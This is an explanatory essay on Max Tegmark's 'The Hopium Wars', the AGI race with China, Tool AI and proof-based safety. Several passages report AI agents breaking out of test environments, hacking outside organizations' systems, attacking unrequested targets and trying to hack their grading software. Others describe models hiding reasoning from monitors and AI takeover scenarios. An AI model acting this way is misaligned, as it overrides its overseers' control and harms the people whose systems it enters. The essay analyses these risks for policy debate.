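# Max Tegmark's case for Tool AI and his essay "The Hopium Wars"

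## The strategy Tegmark opposed: a democratic coalition that reaches AGI first

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark argued against a plan for the United States and its democratic allies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. The plan was gaining support in American and allied security, technology and AI safety circles. Nobody knows how to control AGI, he wrote, so the country that builds it first will lose along with everyone else. He wanted governments to hold AGI back and promote "Tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals.

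Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who first became known for his work in cosmology. His research group has worked on AI safety since 2017. He is also co-founder and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on dangerous technology. He therefore writes both as a researcher assessing his own field and as a campaigner promoting a policy.

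Tegmark defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, a definition he takes from DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at essentially all cognitive tasks. Many researchers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence quickly, because an AI that can do any intellectual work can also do AI research. Tegmark worries most about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down the most important AI systems. Alignment and control are separate remedies for that danger. Alignment means giving an AI system goals that match what people want, so that it behaves well without being forced to and engineers, ideally, never need to stop it. Control means that engineers can stop a system whatever its goals are.

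### The entente strategy

The best-known advocate of the plan is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* sketched what the world might look like five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", if everything went right. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and instead described a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". That is a higher bar than Legg's, and closer to superintelligence than to human-level AI.

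Most of his essay is hopeful, with long passages on curing disease and reducing poverty. He was much less sure about politics. He saw no strong reason to think AI would favor democracy the way he expected it to favor health, and he noted that it would probably make propaganda and surveillance, the autocrat's main tools, much more effective. Democracies would have to secure a good outcome deliberately, and his "current guess at the best way to do this" was what he called an entente strategy.

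In the first half of the plan, a coalition of democracies gets ahead by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly (training ever more capable models with more computing power), and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei thought even a temporary lead might be enough.

In the second half of the strategy, the coalition uses its AI-based military superiority as a stick and a share in the benefits of powerful AI as a carrot. It offers that share to a wider and wider group of countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s program through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology abroad. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until their best option is to take the same bargain and give up competing with the democracies. Amodei hoped that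 this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved, when Francis Fukuyama's thesis that liberal democracy had triumphed for good looked most plausible.

Amodei took the word "entente" from RAND, an American research organization that has advised the US military since the 1940s. He wrote in a footnote that it was the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that sets out roughly the same strategy.

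Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a related case a few months earlier in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and urged the United States to keep a healthy lead over China. He argued partly from safety, reasoning that a country far ahead can use some of its lead to fix a problem, while a country with a rival weeks behind probably won't. Amodei's later position depends heavily on the same idea.

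### The case for getting there first

The strongest form of the argument assumes that somebody will build powerful AI whatever the democracies do. Amodei wrote that the basic development of the technology "seems inevitable" because market forces drive it. If he is right, a democracy that declines to build it only lets someone else get it first.

An authoritarian government might reach AGI first. Today such a government needs informers, censors and police, who have limited time and, in some cases, consciences. With powerful AI, it could read every message and watch every street. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, Amodei warned of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" with this kind of surveillance. Dictatorships have often fallen when soldiers refused to fire, and autonomous weapons would remove that check. According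 to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei's main concern about such weapons was that they would leave too few "fingers on the button".

A regime with these tools might never fall from within, and if AI also gave it the strongest military, nobody could remove it from outside. People rebuilt after past tyrannies ended, but a permanent one, like human extinction, could not be undone. Democracies don't have to be especially wise for this argument to hold, because voters can remove a government that misuses AI as long as elections still work. Amodei's absolute opposition to mass surveillance and AI propaganda at home suggests that he doesn't take working elections for granted.

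The deepest disagreement is probably over whether loss of control is a greater danger than lasting authoritarian rule, as a commenter on *The Hopium Wars* pointed out. People who fear dictatorship more will accept some risk from haste, while those who think hasty development will very probably end in machines taking over see no benefit in being first.

Amodei expected his plan to be very difficult and to require "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance of carrot and stick. The larger gap is that he assumes the AI is aligned. He proposed the plan in an essay about what happens when things go well, and remarks there that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". He therefore describes in some detail how a coalition might use its lead, but explains little about why it would still control the systems that gave it the lead.

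### Tegmark's reply

Tegmark criticized that gap within days in his essay "The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion". "Hopium", from "hope" and "opium", is slang for false hope that works like a drug. The essay appeared in mid-October 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. A link post on the Effective Altruism Forum shortened the title to "The AGI Entente Delusion".

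*The Hopium Wars* opens with Amodei's description of the strategy. Tegmark reads its phrase "scaling quickly" as code for racing to build AGI. He argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both sides will cut corners on safety. He then claims that AGI will probably arrive before anyone has solved alignment or control, and his argument depends only on that order, whatever the exact date. He concludes that this is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that smarter-than-human AI could take over, and says they differ from him only in predicting that they will keep control. He proposes instead that each country adopt binding safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Tool AI that met the standards could go ahead at full speed, while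 AGI would wait until its makers could show that they could control it. Once the United States and China had each adopted their own standards, they would have reason to harmonize them and press other countries to follow.

### Where Amodei stands in late 2026

Amodei held to the 2024 plan for well over a year. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in early 2025, he wrote that export controls had become "even more existentially important". His January 2026 essay still recommended an entente of democracies, as a hostile critic noted in Current Affairs. Anthropic also said in 2026 that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment", and described computing power as the most important ingredient of their advantage.

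In September 2026 Amodei changed his mind about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable, for two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions) had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the software grading their work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

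He also said that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023, when FLI called for one, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn more from current models, and he now believes that even an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

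This is a real retreat from "scaling quickly", but Amodei moved much less on China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as agreeing with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei argued that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and that if they got through those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concluded that democracies can slow down by no more than the size of their lead.

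That limit is tight, because Amodei puts American companies "rarely more than 6-12 months" ahead of Chinese models, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The extra year or two he would like is longer than the lead he thinks he has, which helps explain why he keeps the other parts of the entente strategy. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. He predicted that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026). By 2026 the lead was not only a means of setting terms for the rest of the world,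 as it had been in 2024, but also a source of time for safety work, much as Aschenbrenner had proposed.

The third step of his September plan is coordination with China, which conflicts with the aim of keeping China behind. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to the Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times, a state newspaper, that Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. These public statements are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in a negotiation. Bauschard raises the more worrying possibility that Chinese leaders might respond to the prospect of an overwhelming American lead by acting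 against Taiwan or the American AI effort while they still could. He agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds it odd that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes when discussing China that the same systems will obey the state that owns them.

In November, Amodei (2026) followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes American legislation and describes what Anthropic had already done. The company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. As an experiment, it had also committed to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in its own AI research and development. Six weeks is between a ninth and a quarter of the lead Amodei describes, but research continued during the delay,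 so it probably reduced the lead by less than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low.

In the same essay, Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also backs three bills on chips and exports and considers the American advantage large enough to allow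 reasonable precautions. Lifland and his colleagues, by contrast, think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead would allow, and so would probably require a deal with China.

Amodei has not ruled out such a deal. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone. He believes AI can be built safely, but writes that Anthropic would also halt if it "ever came to believe differently". Tegmark had argued two years earlier that nobody racing to build AGI was likely to learn how to build it safely in time.

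## Why Tegmark calls the AGI race a suicide race

In an ordinary arms race, the winner is better off than the loser, so both sides have a reason to keep building. They usually stop only under a treaty that lets each check on the other. In the race that *The Hopium Wars* describes, the winner loses too, so a government that understood this would stop its own companies even without an agreement with its rival.

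Tegmark predicts that AGI will arrive before anyone can control it, and he argues that an AGI nobody controls would take power from everyone, including the company and the government that built it. In his view, the United States or the Chinese Communist Party would therefore disempower itself by letting one of its country's companies build uncontrollable AGI.

### Why AGI might come before control

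Tegmark argues that much of what companies call alignment is training a language model not to produce harmful text, such as slurs or instructions for bioweapons. This changes the model's output but may not change its goals. He compares it to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views, which might only produce a better liar. Researchers can't easily check whether the goals have changed, because they have no good way to measure or even define them. Developers train the model only to predict the next word, but to do that well it has to model the goals of the people who wrote the text, so it can simulate many different goals.

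He also expected the first AGI to be a hybrid, combining a language model with long-term memory, databases, code compilers and other tools. He thought research on aligning such systems was too primitive to call a coherent field. He was right about the form, since the leading AI agents of 2026 are built roughly this way. It is less clear whether hybrids are harder to control. One reader of the essay thought they might be easier to control, because a monitor can inspect every compiler call and every note the model saves to memory.

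Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed with him to publish an actual plan for aligning or controlling a hybrid AGI. If a company claimed to have a plan but kept it from competitors, he would conclude that it was lying. A company with a plan would have good reason to share it, because even if it lost the race, it would be better off if the winner could control the AGI.

Several readers responded. Noosphere89, a pseudonymous commenter, proposed training models on large synthetic datasets that show human values, before the models become capable enough to manipulate their evaluators. Another reader suggested frequently reminding an agent of its goal and its role as a cautious assistant, and having it check major actions against written ethical principles. Tegmark answered Noosphere89 that the proposal contained no proofs or quantitative risk bounds, which society already demands for airplanes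 and nuclear reactors. It seems reasonable to ask for these before anyone launches AGI, and Tegmark does so in the essay too, but he challenged critics only to publish a plan. Plans exist, but there isn't good evidence that any of them would work on a system smarter than the people checking it. In a 2025 paper, Tegmark's own group had weaker models oversee stronger ones in a set of games, and found that oversight fails more often as the capability gap between them grows.

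AI capability has since advanced quickly. In a July 2026 interview with Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark cited a paper he co-wrote that put GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%. In November the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The forecasters all now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

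Other forecasters expect a slower path. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the chance of such an explosion by then above 50%. Tegmark writes that the exact date is irrelevant to his argument, but alignment researchers have a much better chance of succeeding before AGI arrives if they have 14 years left rather than one or two.

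The evidence on control is more mixed. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This supports Tegmark's suspicion that good behavior in training may not go very deep, though poor generalization is not the same as hiding bad goals. Lindsey also worries that developers are losing one of their main ways of catching problems, which is reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This also weakens the hope that hybrids will be easy to monitor.

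Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced all ten. They also held up on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. If AI can speed up alignment research this much, the gap that worries Tegmark could narrow. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these failures partly because public benchmarks can measure them, and nobody has a comparable benchmark for a model's ultimate goals.

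Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025) that he considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

### What the 2026 incidents add

Tegmark also used the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face that worried Amodei as a concrete example. He told Democracy Now! that an OpenAI agent had worked on a task for four and a half days before it broke out of the company's systems and into those of four other organizations. He conceded that the incident did no enormous harm but called it a "canary in the coal mine" for what would happen with superintelligence. In an October interview with the science communicator Brian Keating, recounted in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), he stressed that the agents had cooperated, suspected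 each other of cheating and come into conflict. He returned to the subject in November in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*.

Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, describes a debate with Tegmark over whether the AI in the breakout had gone rogue or people had made a mistake. Neither trusted companies to regulate themselves, and both wanted to give AI systems no more access than their work requires.

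Both explanations can be true. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses separate incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems or took other unauthorized actions online during testing. The company blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A misconfigured test environment explains how some of the models reached the internet, but not what they did there. The testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so these incidents are weaker evidence about released products. But they are fairly strong evidence that developers can't yet rely on the goals of their current agents, which are still short of AGI.

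### Why the builder would lose too

Tegmark's second claim, that uncontrolled AGI would take power from its makers, rests mostly on analogy. He cites Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and he often points out that at the zoo the smarter species is outside the cages. In the Keating interview he called superintelligent AI a new species, defining a species as something that can preserve its complexity and copy itself. Such machines could harm people without hating them. If they wanted to cover California with data centers and the residents objected, they might treat the residents as people treat ants on a building site. He complained that those who expect humans to stay in charge never explain how humans would control billions of machines that think faster and share knowledge almost instantly. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, argues similarly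 that AGI would absorb power instead of granting it.

The comparison with species is weak in one respect, because developers train AI systems to be helpful to people, whereas evolution did not shape humans to be helpful to ants. Patel notes that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. Still, Tegmark's conclusion could hold even if takeover isn't certain, since it depends on how large the risk is compared with what a country could gain by winning.

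### A worked example

The following illustrative example is not Tegmark's. Two countries can each race to build AGI or hold back. If one wins with an AGI that stays under control, it gets +10 and the other gets −10. If AI takes over, each gets −100, and if nobody builds AGI, each gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so each has an expected payoff of 0 as long as AI stays under control. Let *p* be the probability of a takeover if your country races.

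| What the rival does | Your result if you hold back | Your result if you race | Racing pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back whatever you do | 0 | 10 − 110*p* | *p* is below about 9% |
| Races only if you do | 0 | −100*p* | never |
| Builds whatever you do, with a 50% takeover risk on its own | −55 | −100*p* | *p* is below 55% |

Tegmark's case is strong if the rival will hold back as long as you do. Racing can then be better than holding back only if the takeover risk is below about 9% and the rival doesn't start racing too. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Hubinger puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The comparison is loose because that estimate isn't conditional on a two-country race, but a risk of that size would already be too high. Tegmark thinks that a Western race "virtually guarantees"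 a Chinese one, which corresponds to the second row, where racing is never better than holding back.

The result changes if the rival will build AGI regardless. Holding back then leaves you with an even chance of takeover and an even chance of losing to the rival, for an average of −55. Racing is better unless it raises the takeover risk from 50% to more than 55%. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* made this point without numbers, commenting that if the United States is highly confident that China will pursue AGI anyway, racing could be its best option even when takeover is very likely. Tegmark did not reply.

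The "highly confident" condition is important, though. Suppose the takeover risk is 50% whether one country races or both do. Racing then gains you 5 points if the rival would have built AGI anyway, but leaves you 50 points worse off if the rival would have held back with you. You would need to be about 91% sure that the rival won't stop for racing to make sense. Tegmark also expects a race to make both sides cut corners on safety, which could easily add more than five percentage points of risk and cancel the gain. Amodei hopes that a careful country in the lead would reduce the risk, and if he is right, racing against a determined rival makes sense at any level of danger.

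### Would China hold back?

A commenter named Akash raised a scenario with Tegmark in which there was compelling evidence that China's leaders wanted AGI as quickly as possible and would not cooperate. Akash thought the United States would then have to race, or give up and hope that China changed course. Tegmark replied that each country would abstain out of self-interest, and that it was a mistake to think they would do so only because of an agreement. That explains why he doesn't expect this scenario to arise, but not what the United States should do if it does.

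Tegmark wrote that neither government was acting on this self-interest yet because a well-funded disinformation campaign, like those for tobacco and leaded gasoline, had kept leaders from understanding the payoffs. He may be right, but this explanation makes his claim about self-interest hard to test, because a government that stops would fit the claim and one that races could be said to have been misled.

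Another reader noted that a country could impose strict safety standards on consumer products while secretly building AGI for its military. Each side would need to trust the other to apply its standards everywhere, which takes international cooperation. Self-interest alone would be enough only if everyone already agreed that AGI was very likely to be uncontrollable, which is the point in dispute. Tegmark did not answer this objection, and it may be the most damaging one to his claim that restraint can start without a treaty. In a related comment, a reader warned that a government might want a dangerous AGI in a sealed laboratory just to study it, and that warnings about the danger could lead it to spend more. The 2026 incidents, in which agents got out of test environments, should lower confidence in containing an AGI this way.

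Tegmark has kept to his position on China. In a 2025 talk summarized in Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, he dismissed the "But China" argument as a lobbyist's tactic. In July 2026 President Trump said of AI that "whoever wins with AI is going to win". Tegmark answered on Democracy Now! that whoever built superintelligence first would lose, and that the Chinese government likes control too much to let a company create something that could overthrow it. As evidence, he cited China's crackdown on AI companions and its law requiring labels on AI-generated content. But a state could enforce these product rules while building AGI in secret.

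A November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, is better evidence. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It suggests that people close to the leadership take Tegmark's central worry seriously. But Chinese companies have kept building, and by Amodei's estimate they are rarely more than a year behind American ones. Beijing may fear an American monopoly on AGI even more than AGI itself, much as Amodei fears a Chinese monopoly.

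Tegmark also notes that Leonid Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter made deals on nuclear weapons even though they had little trust in each other. This is a fair reply to people who think agreement with China is impossible, but it is weaker support for unilateral restraint, since the two governments negotiated their limits and kept large arsenals. Erdil and Kokotajlo, who disagree about timelines, both told Patel that if a global treaty is necessary, it would be wise to stop antagonizing China.

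### The costs of holding back

The commenter Noosphere89 raised a different objection, that permanent authoritarianism might be more likely than an AI takeover. Noosphere89 guessed that Amodei would put the chance of such authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody intervened, compared with 5–25% for an AI catastrophe. Similarly, Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about some people using it to oppress others.

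Another reader showed that part of this disagreement may be about control after all. The probability of permanent authoritarian rule by humans is the probability that humans keep control of AI, multiplied by the probability of such rule if they do. Two people can agree on the second probability and still reach opposite conclusions because one thinks humans will probably lose control first.

Tegmark replied to Noosphere89 that even someone who thought dictatorship much more likely than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. He expected both countries to develop powerful but controllable AI instead, and to go on deterring each other as nuclear powers do now. His reply is persuasive if both countries stop racing. In the worked example, counting a rival's victory as −50 instead of −10 makes no difference if the rival holds back, but if the rival builds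 AGI anyway, it raises the highest takeover risk at which racing is still the better choice from 55% to about 69%. Fear of dictatorship is therefore a reason to race only if you also believe the dictatorship won't stop.

The last objection concerns how long any ban could hold. A commenter called Nathan expected better hardware and algorithms to keep cutting the cost of AGI even if governments stopped large training runs and new data centers immediately. He thought that within about ten years someone could build a self-improving AGI in a small private data center, then on a home server, and eventually on an ordinary personal computer. To prevent this, governments would have to inspect each other's secret military sites, confiscate powerful computers and block encrypted traffic, and he didn't believe they would. Tegmark didn't answer this in the thread, although he wrote in his essay that humanity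 could wait "another couple of decades" for beneficial AGI. If Nathan's estimate is roughly right, national bans would become very hard to enforce about halfway through that wait.

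## What Tegmark means by Tool AI and how it would be kept under control

Tegmark doesn't think people would lose much by waiting decades for AGI, because Tool AI could give them almost everything they want from AI in the meantime. *The Hopium Wars* defines Tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. His examples include self-driving cars, personalized teaching, research on better energy technology, and the AI for predicting protein structure behind the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He also includes today's military AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons.

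The term "Tool AI" is older than the essay and used to mean something else. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an early AI safety organization. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool only reports the result to the user. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

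The two definitions classify some important cases differently. A driverless car carries out the actions it chooses, so it is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, but it is one of Tegmark's main examples of a tool. Karnofsky also thought that an AGI could run as a tool and would then be far safer. Tegmark says that AGI isn't Tool AI at present, because nobody knows how to control it. He requires someone to show that people can control the program, while Karnofsky's test is what the program does with its answer.

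Tegmark presented the idea to a wider audience on November 12, 2024, at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. According to Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI*, he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". He argued that it was unnecessary because tools could cure diseases and prevent accidents without it. To show that it was undesirable, he asked who wanted AI to help cure diseases, and many people raised their hands. He saw no hands when he asked who wanted AI that would make humanity obsolete and replace it. This is weak evidence that people don't want AGI, since his second question assumed that it would replace humanity. He thought AGI was preventable because governments had banned human cloning and bioweapons while biotech companies kept producing new medicines.

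### Safety standards

Tegmark proposes binding national standards with tiers based on risk, much as governments barely regulate hammers but strictly regulate fentanyl. A low-risk AI product would face few rules or none.

The company would have to show that its product met the standard, so regulators wouldn't need to prove that it was dangerous. For AGI, the company would also need a quantitative safety guarantee, meaning a stated and justified upper limit on the probability of a failure. Tegmark notes that regulators already require such figures elsewhere. He puts the failure rate of jet engines below 0.0001%, or one in a million, per hour and the risk of a nuclear meltdown below the same figure per year.

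These figures are hard to apply to AI. Amodei expects powerful AI to run in millions of copies, and a million copies failing at the jet-engine rate would produce about one failure every hour. A regulator would therefore have to limit the combined risk from all the copies. Stated risks can also be badly wrong. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, or 250 times the rate Tegmark gives. Engineers learned from those accidents, and newer reactors are probably safer, but people might not get a second chance after losing control of an AGI.

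A company couldn't sell AGI until it could provide the guarantee, just as it can't sell a drug that regulators haven't approved. Tegmark thinks this would give companies a strong incentive to work on control, because an AGI that met the requirement would be very profitable. He would restrict development as well as sales, as governments do for bioengineering work that could cause a pandemic. This seems necessary, since an uncontrollable system could cause harm before anyone sold it.

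Harmonizing the American and Chinese standards would make it easier for companies to export. Tegmark wants the two countries to press others to follow so that companies can't escape the rules by moving to places with weak or corrupt governments. In Lisbon he named North Korea as a place where the two countries would have to stop AGI development.

No country has rules this strict. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Tegmark was still contrasting the rules for AI companies with those for drug companies (Digital Watch, *Town Hall*, 2026). The closest equivalent is probably the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access,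 and fine providers 3%...*, 2026).

The Act is binding and tiered, as Tegmark wanted. But a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, and it doesn't have to quantify the risk of losing control. The Act also exempts some research, and in October The Next Web reported that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got out and hacked other systems. If they are right, the Commission can act against a dangerous product but has little power over the development that Tegmark also wants to restrict.

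### Programs that come with a proof

Tegmark wants a mathematical guarantee that AI will stay under control. Engineers can estimate how often jet engines fail from millions of hours of flight, but nobody can collect such a record for AGI takeovers. He and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described the method a year before his essay, in *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). The paper presented it as the only path to controllable AGI, whereas in Lisbon Tegmark presented it as a way to make tools.

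The method is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification. A person writes the specification, which states in a formal language what the program must do. An AI then writes the program and the proof, and a small program called a proof checker tests every step of the proof. Nobody has to trust the AI, because even a superintelligent one couldn't get an invalid proof past a checker that works correctly. Checking a proof is quick, even when finding it requires searching through an enormous number of possibilities. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker that is only 300 lines of Python, short enough for a person to read and understand.

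Suppose you want a program that sorts a list of numbers. You might specify only that the output must be in order. The AI could then write a program that always returns an empty list, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof would be valid and the checker would accept it. The empty list would still pass if you added that every number in the output must come from the input. The specification must also require that each number appears exactly as often in the output as in the input.

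This can happen in practice. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, found in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) that trivial solutions could satisfy a handful of their specifications, either because an AI had translated the specifications badly from another language or because the people who wrote them had left something out. "Vericoding" is Tegmark's term for having an AI write both a program and the proof that it meets a formal specification, unlike "vibe coding", where a person describes the program in plain English and hopes that the result works.

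The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine ordinary language models on more than 2,000 tasks in each language, usually giving a model five attempts at a task and showing it the error messages after each failure. At least one model solved 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 82% in Dafny. The best single model in each language solved 18%, 31% and 68%, respectively. Dafny was probably easiest because its software finds much of the proof automatically.

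Tegmark also cites a rise from 68% to 96% in about a year, but on an easier task, in which the program already exists and the AI only has to complete the proof. The comparison also overstates the improvement, because the 68% was the best single model's score in June 2024, while the 96% counts every task that at least one model solved. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) distinguished proof alone from vericoding, but the short summary published with the transcript of his talk applies the 96% to his whole proposal.

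AI has since become much better at the harder task. At least one of the 2025 models solved 8% of the 161 Lean tasks from an older benchmark, CLEVER. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested newer AI agents on CLEVER, and the best wrote verified programs for 92% of the tasks that had a sound specification. The agents had better tools, and the 92% excludes tasks with faulty specifications, so the real improvement is somewhat smaller than it looks.

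The faulty tasks are the more worrying result for Tegmark's plan. Sosso and colleagues judged that the human-written specification was arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 tasks, and the CLEVER team accepted every one of these findings. The tasks were short programming exercises, far simpler than anything a regulator would need to specify for a powerful AI system. Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a partial remedy called Clover, which checks whether the program, its formal annotations and a plain-language description agree. This can catch mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the specification captures what people wanted.

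### From neural networks to verified software

Most of the benchmark's tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, but Tegmark's proposal is much larger in scale. He proposes that people stop deploying their most powerful neural networks and use them only to discover new knowledge and algorithms, which AI would then turn into verified software. Tegmark said that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the method as code and then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer.

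A network could write down what it has learned, or researchers could extract it with mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings. Neither method can yet turn a whole language model into readable code. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that a network may need to be at least as capable as an AGI before it can write down everything it has learned, and that some researchers think this would be too late. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark conjectured that networks will be able to put a larger share of their knowledge into code as they approach superintelligence, which would mean that his method works best on the systems that are most dangerous to build.

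Proofs also protect only the people who require them, so Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the required standard. They also suggest chips that stop working without a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, an idea they credit to Aguirre. A regulator could shut down a dangerous system by withholding the tokens. Such chips would make the standards much easier to enforce, but someone would first have to replace or control most of the world's advanced chips.

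### Is a controllable tool possible?

Gordon, a commenter on *The Hopium Wars*, pointed to a long-standing argument that tools only look safer than other AI, since they might still seek power as a means to their goals and could do great harm even under human control. Tegmark replied that he had defined Tool AI as controllable, so regulators would prohibit the release of any system without a quantitative guarantee. Governments already limit who can use tools that are controllable but dangerous, such as plastic explosives. Gordon was not satisfied. He thought "tool AI" had become a confusing new name for safe or aligned AI, and that the proposal amounted to "build AI safely" without enough detail to act on.

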